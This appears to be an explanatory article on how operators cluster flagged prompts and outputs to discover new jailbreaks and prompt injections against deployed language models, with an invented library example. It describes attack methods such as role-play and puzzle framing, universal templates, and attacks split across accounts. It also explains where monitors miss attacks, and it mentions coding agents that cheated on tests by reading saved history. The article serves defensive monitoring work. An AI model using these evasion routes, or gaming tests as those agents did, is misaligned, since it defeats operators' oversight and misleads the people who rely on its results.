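# Clustering flagged prompts and outputs to discover new attacks on deployed language models

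## What clustering is meant to find, and how the process runs

A company that offers a public language model keeps records of what people ask and what the model answers. Some users try to get the model to break its rules, sometimes in ways the company has never seen. Clustering is one method for noticing these new attacks early. The company collects records that already look suspicious, an algorithm groups them by similarity, and staff examine the groups that don't match any attack they know. The algorithm works without a predefined list of attack types, so a new type can in principle appear as its own group.

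The operator is the company or team that runs such a service. A flagged record is a prompt, a response or a whole conversation marked as suspicious by a classifier, a model refusal, a user report or a reviewer.

### Why classifiers and human readers are not enough

Operators can screen traffic with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary requests. It can be close to perfect on attacks that resemble its examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models reading them. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, a classifier based on the model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. (AUC, the area under the curve, is 1 when a classifier ranks every attack above every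 harmless prompt and 0.5 when it is no better than guessing.) When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points across the six collections that Fomin compared individually.

Fomin attributes the drop to the classifiers relying partly on clues to where a prompt came from. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. Collections differ in format and source as well as in the attacks they contain, so the drop reflects more than the novelty of the attacks.

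Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, came closer to answering that question. For each of five attack strategies, they trained a classifier on the other four and tested it on the one left out. The classifier missed no attacks from two of the strategies and 4% from each of two others. It missed 8% from the fifth, which gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules and was the strategy least like the rest. The true miss rates may be higher. The researchers sorted most of the prompts by strategy using another classifier, which was right somewhat more than 80% of the time, so some examples of the left-out strategy may have been in the training set.

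A classifier can therefore detect attacks that closely resemble known ones. It is weakest on the attacks least like them, which operators most need to hear about. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) also found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a classifier left unchanged misses more attacks as the months pass.

A capable general-purpose model used as a judge has a similar gap. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) examined coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks step by step. Some of the agents had cheated on a test by looking up the answer in the project's saved history. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one such lookup routine, and recognised the cheating only after the researchers gave it a report of the problem. This is one episode, and it concerns agents cheating on a test, not users attacking a service, but in both cases a judge may miss what it hasn't been told to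 look for.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists monitoring and logging user activity among the ways operators can identify attacks and respond to them. But the logs soon become too large for staff to read in full. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a clustering system at the AI company Anthropic, reports millions of messages a day.

### The terms

The definitions use an invented example, in which a library runs a reading assistant on a language model safety-trained never to give away the ending of a detective story.

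A *jailbreak* is a prompt meant to make a model produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a reader asks the assistant to speak as a gossiping butler who has no rule against revealing endings, and then asks who killed the colonel. The role-play is the *attack technique*, the way the reader builds the prompt to get past the assistant's rule. The question about the colonel is the *payload*, the forbidden request itself.

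*Prompt injection* is text supplied by an attacker that overrides the instructions of the application or its user. For example, if the library has told its assistant to recommend only books on its own shelves, a publisher could hide a line in the online catalogue the assistant reads, telling it to recommend the publisher's titles instead. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, points out that jailbreaks and injections overlap but neither category contains the other. The hidden catalogue line is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it overrides the library's instructions without breaking a safety rule. When the butler prompt is sent to a model with no application around it, there are no instructions to override, so it is only a jailbreak.

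Separating technique from payload matters because attackers reuse techniques. Piet and colleagues concentrate on jailbreaks that work with any payload, which they call universal jailbreaks. People posted these on a public website with a blank where the payload goes. NIST observes that different kinds of misuse often use the same techniques. Damianakis and Psounis observe that an attacker can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while building the attack in the same way.

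Clustering depends on this reuse. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of 50-token strings from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at around 10^250, far too many to search. But they argue that effective attacks follow comparatively few strategies. They expect attacks that share a strategy to lie close together, with gaps between strategies. This is a conjecture, and it can help an operator only if the measure of closeness reflects how attackers build their prompts, not just what the prompts are about.

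The measure usually comes from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text so that similar texts get similar lists. "When does the library open?" and "What are your opening hours?" should get nearly the same list, and a soup recipe should get a very different one. Commonly used models turn a text into 384 to 768 numbers, according to *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic* (Prakash, 2026), a practical guide to clustering language model logs. A *cluster* is a group of records that an algorithm puts together because they are similar, without using predefined categories. Given a month of letters to the library, the algorithm might put thirty complaints about a broken lift in one cluster, even if nobody had created a category for lifts.

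Last, an *attack signature* is a description, rule or set of examples precise enough to recognise further uses of one attack technique. The term comes from computer security. NIST's glossary entry for *signature* gives several meanings, including a distinguishing pattern, such as a string of code in a virus, and a set of characteristics that identifies known malware and some new variants of it. The second, broader meaning fits language better, because the next reader may replace the butler with a housemaid. A useful signature here would describe any invented character who is exempt from the rule and then has to answer a question about an ending, rather than list story details such as murdered colonels.

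### Classification, anomaly detection and clustering

*Supervised classification* starts from past prompts that someone has labeled as attacks or harmless, perhaps with the type of attack as well. The program uses these examples to predict the label of the next prompt, and it will probably recognize an attack that resembles those it has seen.

*Anomaly detection* looks for single records that are far from everything else in the logs. If a reader sends the library's assistant a page of random punctuation, an anomaly detector should pick it out, but it cannot distinguish an attack from accidental typing.

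Clustering is meant to find groups of records that are odd in the same way. Suppose forty users in one week disguise a forbidden question as a crossword clue. A classifier trained only on attacks that use invented characters may mistake each prompt for a harmless puzzle. An anomaly detector may do worse as the trick spreads, because each crossword prompt now has thirty-nine close neighbours. Clustering uses those neighbours as evidence, so it is of little use against an attack that occurs only once.

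Zhong and colleagues make a related distinction between behaviour that is rare overall and behaviour that is more common in one group than in others. In one case, they compared a coding model with four others. The model consulted the project's history, an ordinary thing for a programmer to do, in only 79 of its 4,006 actions. Those 79 actions formed a visible clump distinctive of that model, and inspecting it led the researchers back to the known flaw in the test.

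They also warn that distinctive does not mean harmful, since many differences between models are legitimate differences of approach. They therefore evaluate their tool by how many items a person has to read before reaching a confirmed problem. They do not measure accuracy, as they would for a classifier, because the tool gives no verdicts. In a test with deliberately unsolvable coding tasks, a reviewer following the tool's ranking would have reached a confirmed problem at about the fourth action, compared with about the ninety-first for a reviewer reading at random. The ranking compares groups of runs, so these numbers do not carry over to every clustering method, but the measure suits any system whose output goes to a human reader.

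### What "new" can mean

Staff who open an unfamiliar cluster may find a new technique, such as the crossword clue if nobody at the library has seen it before. The operator then needs a new signature for it, and may also need to change the model or the application.

They may instead be looking at a known technique with a new payload. For example, people who used the gossiping butler to ask about novels may start using it to ask about television dramas. An embedding that responds mainly to subject matter can make this look like a new attack. The old signature may still work if it describes the butler rather than the novels, in which case the operator only has to check that its rules cover television.

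A coordinated campaign can be new without using a new technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes laboratories that sent the company's model large numbers of prompts to train their own models on the responses. One typical prompt asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is harmless in itself, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, which revealed the campaign. A signature based on the wording alone would also catch honest users who want help with data. The useful evidence is which accounts sent the prompts and when, and the response is to act against those accounts.

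The cluster may also contain no attack. Tamkin and colleagues found groups of flagged conversations in which users were asking for advice on job applications or discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The algorithm only groups similar records, so a person has to find out which of these explanations is correct.

### Ten prompts through the process

The usual process is to collect records, represent them as numbers, group them, test the groups for signs of an emerging attack, review the promising ones and write a signature. Prakash describes much the same sequence and runs its central steps on 500 examples from a public collection of conversations, split equally among benign, toxic and jailbreak examples. The run showed that groups form, but Prakash did not test whether clustering would expose a previously unknown attack.

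Here is an invented week at the library, tidier than real traffic, where attacks usually combine several techniques, as Damianakis and Psounis found.

| Prompts | How the reader frames the request | What the reader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | As a crossword clue | The endings of four different detective novels |
| 5–7 | As a question to the gossiping butler | The endings of three television dramas |
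| 8–9 | As a plain question | To know whether a novel's ending would upset a child |
| 10 | As a long run of random characters | Unclear |

The library first collects the week's flagged records. A classifier marked six of them, the model refused three, and a reader reported one. Staff remove names and other personal details but keep the time, the response and a code for each account.

Next, an embedding model converts each prompt into a list of numbers. The four crossword prompts should end up close together even though they concern four different novels, but an unsuitable model may instead place each one near other prompts about the same novel.

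A clustering algorithm then groups the prompts. The library has set the minimum cluster size, the fewest records that can form a cluster, at two. The algorithm returns three clusters: the crosswords, the butlers and the worried parents. It treats the random characters as a noise point, which belongs to no cluster.

Staff compare the clusters with known attacks and with earlier weeks to find emerging clusters, which are coherent, growing and unlike known attacks. The butler prompts match an existing signature, and parents have asked their question at the same rate all year, so neither cluster is emerging. The crossword prompts form an emerging cluster because they are similar to each other, resemble no attack on file, and grew from one on Monday to four by Thursday.

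A reviewer now reads the four crossword prompts with their responses and finds that the assistant gave away two endings. The accounts have no visible connection, so a campaign looks unlikely. The reviewer also notes the butler's move to television and reports the parents' questions as false alarms to the people who maintain the classifier.

Finally, the reviewer writes the signature, which describes a puzzle clue whose answer would reveal the ending of a detective story. The reviewer attaches the four prompts as examples, along with some ordinary crossword questions that the signature must not match. Before the library uses the signature, staff run it on older logs to see how many innocent users it would block and whether anyone had tried the trick before that Monday.

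## Choosing which prompts and outputs to cluster

The library clustered its ten prompts because a classifier, a refusal or a reader's report had flagged each of them. If the classifier had classified the four crossword prompts as ordinary puzzles, the model had answered them and nobody had complained, they would not have been among the week's flagged records, and clustering those records could not have found them. Flagged records are a biased sample of the traffic, with many attacks that the operator already catches and few or none that get past every check.

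Piet and colleagues ran into this bias while collecting harmless prompts for *JailbreaksOverTime*. They took the prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and suspected that some were jailbreaks. To find these, they had another model, Mistral, respond to each prompt and ran OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful text, on the responses. They read the 1,200 prompts whose responses the service flagged and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreak that got a harmless response from Mistral would have stayed in the harmless set.

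Adding a second detector provides more records to cluster, but the new records may be of a different kind. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compared a list of suspicious word patterns with a moderation classifier. Of 223 messages that the classifier flagged as harassment and the word list did not match, only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic content. The paper also examined 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found 4 that at least one should have caught. With so few messages, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 31%.

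### The possible pools

| Pool | What it lets in | What it leaves out | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier hits | Attacks like the classifier's training examples, and harmless prompts on sensitive subjects | Attacks the classifier misses | Moderate, with the same false alarms every week |
| Refusals | Failed attempts, and harmless requests refused by mistake | Attacks that worked | Low, since the model has already done the sorting |
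| User reports | Harm that a user noticed and objected to | Attacks whose only witness is the attacker | Low in volume, but reports vary in quality |
| Traffic around a launch | All uses of a new feature, suspicious or not | Attacks on anything else | High, because most of it is harmless |
| Random sample | Every kind of traffic in proportion | Rare attacks, by chance | Highest for each attack found |

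A classifier's false alarms tend to share a subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), classifiers built to stop jailbreaks wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. A service popular with chemists could therefore collect a large, coherent group of wrongly flagged chemistry questions, which might even grow when the university term began and would look much like an emerging attack.

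A pool of refusals leaves out most successful attacks, but it can show an attacker still experimenting. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives every conversation two labels, one for whether someone attempted to cause or obtain harm and one for whether harmful material appeared. An attempt without harmful material means someone probed the system and the model refused. Harmful material without an attempt by the user can come from a hidden instruction in a document the model read. An operator who collects only suspicious user prompts will miss that kind of prompt injection, because the user asked for something ordinary. User reports may catch more of these attacks, since the user is the victim and has a reason to complain.

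A launch pool contains conversations selected by subject or feature, so it can include attacks that looked suspicious to no one. Tamkin and colleagues report that when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, in October 2024, the company used Claude to pick out conversations involving computer use and then clustered them. Before that year's US elections, a small Claude model answered yes or no to whether each conversation related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. Many of the resulting clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the American political system, but some led to closer review and to the removal of accounts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that clustering 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at the prices of the time, so staff time is probably the larger expense.

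Random samples avoid the bias of the flags but contain few examples of anything rare. A technique that appears in one conversation in a million will be absent from most samples of 500,000 conversations. Operators can combine the two approaches, as Berlin and Swanda did when they tested their labels. For each category of harm, they drew 200 conversations that an automated system suspected and 1,000 that it considered harmless, then weighted the results by how common each group was in ordinary traffic. The same weighting would let an operator estimate how common a cluster is, but it can't reveal an attack that appears in neither sample.

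### How a fixed detector ages

The bias also changes over time, because attackers change their methods while a detector stays the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* measures this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Piet and colleagues took about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and similar sites after checking them by hand. The other 3,000 came from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks with a blank for the payload.

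Nobody had recorded how often people used each template, so the researchers simulated usage from archived vote counts. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws imitated a novice, who picks a template in proportion to its votes, and the rest imitated an experienced user, who picks in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. The researchers then filled each blank with a different payload. The templates are real, but the rise and fall of techniques in the data partly reflects the researchers' assumptions about how attackers behave.

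A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period.

*Self-training* raised that to 99.7%. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers add these prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, and train the next week's detector. People label only the first month's prompts. This did as well as retraining on correct labels for every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice. The researchers attribute the result to jailbreaks changing slowly enough that each week's were similar to earlier ones and the detector could label them correctly.

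Self-training lost most of its benefit when the first detector had only one week of labelled data and retraining was monthly. It caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, compared with 95.5% for a detector that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained on correct labels. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least certain about, to save money, gave slightly worse results than no retraining.

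Entirely new attack techniques are harder for self-training to handle. If the detector labels a prompt that uses one as harmless, the wrong label goes into the training set, and the next detector is trained on it.

### Flagging a jailbreak by what it does

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, *active monitoring*, which looks for the aim that jailbreaks have in common, getting a model to break its rules, and ignores whether their wording resembles earlier attacks. It works in three steps:

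1. The moderation service checks the model's response to each prompt. Only prompts that produced a harmful response go further.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the technique from the payload and leaves a blank where the payload was. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system fills the blank with ten harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral. If the responses contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a jailbreak.

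Counting kinds of harm is better than counting harmful responses, because some long prompts make the model continue the original violent story whatever request goes into the blank. Such a prompt can produce ten harmful responses but scores only one, since they all contain the same kind of harm. A technique that works with any request produces a different kind of harm each time.

The researchers considered using their own detector for the first step but decided against it, because the system would then exclude any attack the detector missed. An operator that clusters only what its main classifier flags has the same problem.

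With false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on these familiar jailbreaks, but active monitoring did better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods for generating jailbreaks that the benchmark did not include. Active monitoring caught 79% of the GCG attacks and 51% of the AutoDAN attacks that produced a harmful response, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. Active monitoring could also have caught roughly four in ten of the benchmark jailbreaks that the detector missed.

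This method also misses some jailbreaks. One with a mild payload may produce nothing that the moderation service flags as harmful, and one written for a specific payload fails when the payload changes. Some jailbreaks nearly filled Mistral's context window, leaving little room for a response. The same moderation service also selects the prompts and classifies the responses, so both steps miss any harm it does not detect.

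Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to show human analysts possible new threats. They did not cluster its results, but its hits would be useful to add to a pool for clustering, since it misses different attacks than an ordinary classifier does. Its first step checks every response, which many operators already do routinely. The ten further tests are practical only because the first step removes most of the traffic.

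### Comparing flags with a second judgement

An operator can also look for gaps in its flags by having a different judge rate the same traffic. Tamkin and colleagues did this with 500,000 conversations drawn at random from Anthropic's consumer service between 31 October and 13 November 2024. A Claude model gave each conversation a *concern score* from 1, completely benign, to 5, in need of immediate review. The researchers then clustered the conversations and compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged.

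Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. They mostly agreed, but each left about half the variation in the other unexplained.

Clusters with many flags and low scores pointed to false alarms. These included the requests for résumé advice, the Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and programming questions that touched on security. The researchers suggest that résumés set off the classifiers because they contain many personal details, which also appear when someone is trying to track or target a person.

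Clusters with high scores and few flags pointed to attacks the classifiers might be missing. The classifiers had flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained fictional role-play on sensitive themes. Clustering only flagged conversations would have left out more than two thirds of the role-play cluster, and jailbreaks are often disguised as role-play. The classifiers did not necessarily miss an attack in each unflagged conversation, since some may have broken no rule.

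The researchers judged the classifiers against the concern score, which they treated as correct. They had checked the score on 200 conversations, where the model's ranking and the human reviewers' ranking had a correlation of 0.84. Half of those conversations came from ones that Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged, so the sample contained a much larger share of clearly harmful conversations than ordinary traffic does, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The sample also provides little evidence about harmful conversations that look innocent, and a technique that gets past the classifiers may well get past the scoring model too.

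Averaging over clusters can also hide a new attack. If ten crossword prompts like the library's landed in a cluster of a thousand real crossword questions, they would barely change its average score. The comparison is good at finding whole subjects that the classifiers handle badly, but less suited to finding a new technique within a harmless subject.

### What counts as one record

The operator also has to decide how much text goes into each record. A single prompt is simplest, but it doesn't show whether the attack worked, and a prompt like "now do the same for the next book" means nothing without the earlier conversation. Responses alone don't show which technique the attacker used. If the library's assistant refuses a butler prompt and a crossword prompt in the same words, the two refusals look identical.

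Users can also get a model to disguise its responses. If a reader first gets the assistant to call the murderer "the teapot", the reply "the teapot did it" looks harmless without the earlier message. To prevent this, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses classifiers that evaluate each response in the context of its conversation. Berlin and Swanda also label whole conversations, because some attacks build up over many messages.

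Whole conversations pose a different problem. If a reader talks about recipes for an hour and tries the crossword trick once, the record will mostly look like cooking. When Tamkin and colleagues checked their model's summaries, the main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some requests, although the model usually kept the more harmful ones. Truncating records can also remove evidence of an attack. The audit of mistreatment stored only the first 600 characters of each message, and for 13.2% of the messages it examined, the pattern that had triggered the detector came after the cutoff. Many of the JailbreakChat templates put the payload at the end, where truncation could remove it.

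Some attacks are hard to detect even from a whole conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had one model divide a hacking task into small jobs and describe each as ordinary engineering work. The model gave the jobs to separate agents, as if the agents belonged to different user accounts. An ordinary monitor that read one agent's work at a time caught about 20% of these attacks, but it caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within a single conversation.

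Their own monitor compares related work across accounts and adds up moderate suspicion scores, even when no single score would justify a refusal. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. An operator who keeps only the records above a fixed threshold discards the weaker scores this method needs.

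Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor became more likely to flag a request. A longer history within the same conversation helped detection only up to a point. Attackers had reused variations of their prompts even after changing accounts, so an account is also too small a unit for some attacks.

It is also hard to tell which records belong to one person. Public collections such as WildChat identify users only by scrambled internet addresses. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that people who share an address look like one user, and that one person using a VPN, which disguises the address, can look like several. Operators can identify users more reliably from account records, though an attacker can still open many accounts. It is safest to store each turn with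 IDs for its conversation, account and agent, so that staff can regroup the records later.

### Near-duplicates and heavy users

Before clustering, the operator should limit how many similar records any one user can contribute. Copies of a prompt have almost identical embeddings and form a tight cluster whether or not they matter. If one reader sends the butler prompt 300 times with small changes, those variants may form the largest cluster of the week and look like a trend among many readers.

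The sampling method can add to the problem. For some samples, Tamkin and colleagues picked model responses at random and then kept one record per conversation, so a conversation with a hundred responses was far more likely to be selected than one with two. For others, including the sample for the concern scores, they picked conversations directly, which gave each the same chance. Neither method limits how much of a sample can come from one person who starts hundreds of short conversations.

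Removing exact copies is easy, but it leaves near-copies, such as a prompt in which a reader has changed the butler into a housemaid. Removing too many near-copies can hide an attack. If forty readers use the crossword trick and the library reduces their prompts to one example, that example falls below the minimum cluster size of two and becomes a noise point. A sensible compromise is to keep at least one record, and at most a few similar ones, from each account that used the prompt.

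The operator should still store the number of copies, the accounts they came from and their dates, because staff will need this information to recognise a coordinated campaign.

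## Representing prompts so that attacks built alike lie close together

The clustering algorithm works only with the embeddings of the library's records, so the embedding model determines which prompts count as similar. Most embedding models place texts on the same topic close together, but an operator looking for new attacks wants to group prompts that are built alike.

### Four prompts and two ways to group them

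Suppose the library receives four prompts that combine two techniques with two payloads.

| | Payload: the ending of a country-house novel | Payload: the ending of a submarine drama |
|---|---|---|
| Technique: gossiping butler | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| Technique: crossword clue | Prompt C | Prompt D |

Operators usually measure closeness with *cosine similarity*. Each list of numbers defines an arrow, and two arrows have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To compute it, a program multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths.

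In a hypothetical embedding, a share *s* of each prompt's arrow comes from the payload and 1 − *s* from the technique. The arrow is √*s* times a payload direction plus √(1 − *s*) times a technique direction, where all payload and technique directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Two prompts that share only a payload then have a similarity of *s*, and two that share only a technique have a similarity of 1 − *s*. The numbers below are invented, and real ones are much less tidy.

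| Pairs | What the prompts share | Similarity if *s* = 0.7 | Similarity if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, B and D | The payload | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A and B, C and D | The technique | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A and D, B and C | Neither | 0 | 0 |

With *s* at 0.7, an algorithm set to find two clusters will group A with C and B with D. Staff will see one cluster about the novel and one about the submarine drama, each containing both techniques. If the butler technique is old and the crossword technique is new, prompt C will be hidden in a cluster with a known attack. The submarine cluster may also look like a new attack.

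When *s* is 0.3, the same algorithm returns a butler cluster and a crossword cluster. The grouping changes when *s* passes 0.5, so the operator needs a representation that gives the payload less weight than the technique.

### Measuring whether clusters match techniques

To test a representation, researchers cluster attacks whose techniques they already know and compare the clusters with the labels. They commonly use four scores.

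The *silhouette* needs no labels. For each record, it takes the average distance to the other records in the same cluster and the average distance to the records in the nearest other cluster. It subtracts the first from the second and divides the difference by the larger of the two. The average over all records is near 1 when clusters are tight and well separated, and near 0 when they overlap. A high silhouette doesn't show that the clusters are useful, because the novel and submarine clusters would score as well as the butler and crossword clusters.

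*Normalized mutual information* (NMI) measures how much knowing a record's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. It is 0 when clusters and labels are independent and 1 when they match exactly.

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) measures how often the clusters and the labels agree on whether two records belong together, corrected for the agreement that random grouping would produce. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) applies the same kind of correction to mutual information. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the maximum agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1, random clusters score about 0, and clusters that are worse than random score below 0.

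Suppose eight prompts use four techniques, two prompts for each, and an algorithm puts every prompt in its own cluster. Knowing a prompt's cluster then identifies its technique, so NMI is 0.8 even though the algorithm has grouped nothing. ARI and AMI, which correct for chance, are both 0 because every way of dividing eight prompts into eight clusters would score the same. NMI overstates the quality of the result more when there are more small groups.

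These scores are not accuracies, so an AMI of 0.5 does not mean that half the records are in the right cluster. Damianakis and Psounis warn that no universal threshold separates good scores from bad ones.

### Comparing wording and comparing meaning

The simplest representation is the text itself. An operator can compare two texts without a model by computing their *edit distance*, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other.

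Edit distance works well for copied jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of jailbreaks shared online, found that they averaged 555 tokens. A 20-token payload would make up less than 4% of such a prompt, so two copies of the same template stay close even when their payloads have nothing in common. But the distance becomes large when an attacker rewrites, translates or encodes the template. Comparing every pair is also slow on large collections, since 100,000 records form about five billion pairs.

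Sentence embeddings can match texts that share few words, and the operator still needs only the text and an embedding model. Their weakness, as in the four-prompt example, is that they group texts by subject more than by form. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) measured this on 62,899 machine-written documents whose subject, form (such as sermon or map) and register (level of formality) vary separately. Some were odd combinations, such as professional sermons about biotechnology. The paper tested 25 set-ups, most of them embedding models, with the number of clusters set to the number of labels. The best ARI was 0.52 for subject, 0.09 for form and 0.07 for register.

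The embeddings did contain information about register. A classifier that Bommarito trained on labelled examples scored 0.60 out of 1 on the eight registers using one model's embeddings. A classifier can learn from labels which numbers in an embedding matter for register, but clustering has no labels and uses the overall distance, which mostly reflects subject. Form and register are only stand-ins for attack technique, and the largest embedding model tested had 596 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

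Real attacks show a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) embedded and plotted records of successful attacks from a public competition. The attacks clustered by the forbidden behaviour they aimed at, and separate attack strategies appeared only as smaller clumps inside those clusters. An operator could therefore cluster twice, first by payload and then within each payload cluster, where mainly the technique varies. Staff would still have to notice that a clump in the novel cluster and a clump in the submarine cluster use the same trick.

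An attack technique can also have its own subject matter. *Do Anything Now* found that most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also ask the model to play a character. An embedding may therefore place the gossiping butler prompt among harmless requests about amateur plays.

An operator could reuse the numbers that its jailbreak detector already computes, but these may give even more weight to the payload. In a detector described in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the words of the harmful request counted for more than the role-play text around them, which is sensible for detecting harm but not for sorting attacks by technique.

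### Describing the technique before embedding it

Another approach is to have a language model describe each prompt's technique and then embed the description. Prompts A and B might both get the description "asks the model to play a character who is exempt from a rule", with no mention of novels or submarines. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) applies this approach to text in general. The user states a criterion, a model summarises each text according to it, and an algorithm clusters the embedded summaries.

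Clustering the harmful requests in attacks separately from the tactics can produce recognisable groups. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that looks for weaknesses in models by attacking them with combinations of requests and tactics. Clustering the successful ones gave 14 groups of requests and 9 families of tactics, including role-playing and obfuscation. However, the program had assembled the attacks from known parts, so the requests and tactics were already separate. With real prompts, a model has to extract the tactic first, as WildTeaming, an earlier project, did with jailbreaks from user conversations.

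Models can recognise attack techniques fairly well when given a list to choose from. For PIAtlas, their catalogue of ways to build injections, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label thousands of attack templates using a list of 34 techniques. One of the researchers labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.92 out of 1, but they contained exactly the same techniques for only 56% of those templates.

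A predefined list of techniques won't include a new one, so discovery depends on free-text descriptions. The model writing them may describe an unfamiliar trick as the nearest familiar one, or describe the same trick differently each time. It may also mention the payload, so that the description reflects the attack's subject as well as its technique. Each record requires an extra model call, and may contain instructions that divert the model from its task. Damianakis and Psounis told their labelling model to treat every record strictly as data.

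### Subtracting the request inside the model

An operator with access to the attacked model's internals can look at its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. To cancel out the payload, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, gave a model each harmful request twice, once on its own and once inside a jailbreak. They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction and subtracted those for the plain request from those for the jailbreak. In the library's case, subtracting the activations for the plain question about the novel from those for prompt A should leave mostly the butler's contribution.

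The researchers used 352 harmful requests, 25 types of jailbreak and four open models. For each model, they plotted the differences for the jailbreak types that worked best on it. Differences from the same type of jailbreak lay close together, whatever the request. This held even for GCG, whose automatically generated strings are unreadable and differ from prompt to prompt. In two of the models, related types, such as jailbreaks that ask for poems and other fictional ones, also lay near each other. This pattern was less clear in the other two models.

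The evidence comes from looking at plots of known jailbreak types, so it doesn't show that an algorithm would have discovered the types by itself. The types also had much in common. The cosine similarities between their average differences were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and subtracting one type's average difference from the model's activations stopped most jailbreaks of the other types. A shared component is useful for a defence but can make the types harder to tell apart.

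The method also requires the request without the jailbreak, which an operator's logs rarely contain. Companies that use a model through another company's service usually cannot see its activations. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for activations in JailExpert, an attack tool, by subtracting the text embedding of the bare request from that of the full prompt.

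Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, trained a small network that needs only the full prompt. They had GPT-4.1 write some prompts with the same goal in different framings, and others with different goals in the same framing. The network takes a model's activations on a prompt and produces two lists of numbers, one meant to represent the goal and the other the framing. Training pulls together the goal lists of prompts that share a goal, and the framing lists of prompts that share a framing.

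The separation was only partial. With Llama-3-8B, the framing of a prompt explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explained 18%. Among the four models in the main comparison, the separation was clearest in Qwen3-4B, where the figures were 29% and 20%. The researchers argue that complete separation would be undesirable, partly because not every goal fits every framing. They used the framing list to detect anomalies and did not cluster it, so whether it would help group new attacks is unknown.

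### Instructing the embedding model

Some embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, which is convenient for an operator because it requires neither the attacked model's internals nor a written description of each prompt. Small models may not follow such instructions well. When Bommarito asked for documents with the same form but a different subject, the best search result scored 0.08 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for the same subject in a different form. The low score may partly reflect how weakly the models represent form.

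Damianakis and Psounis tried a larger model on attacks. They took 4,663 injection templates from 13 *benchmarks*, collections that researchers use to test systems, and replaced each payload with a placeholder. The templates contained 33 of the 34 techniques in 631 combinations. Each combination counted as its own category, so a category had about seven templates on average.

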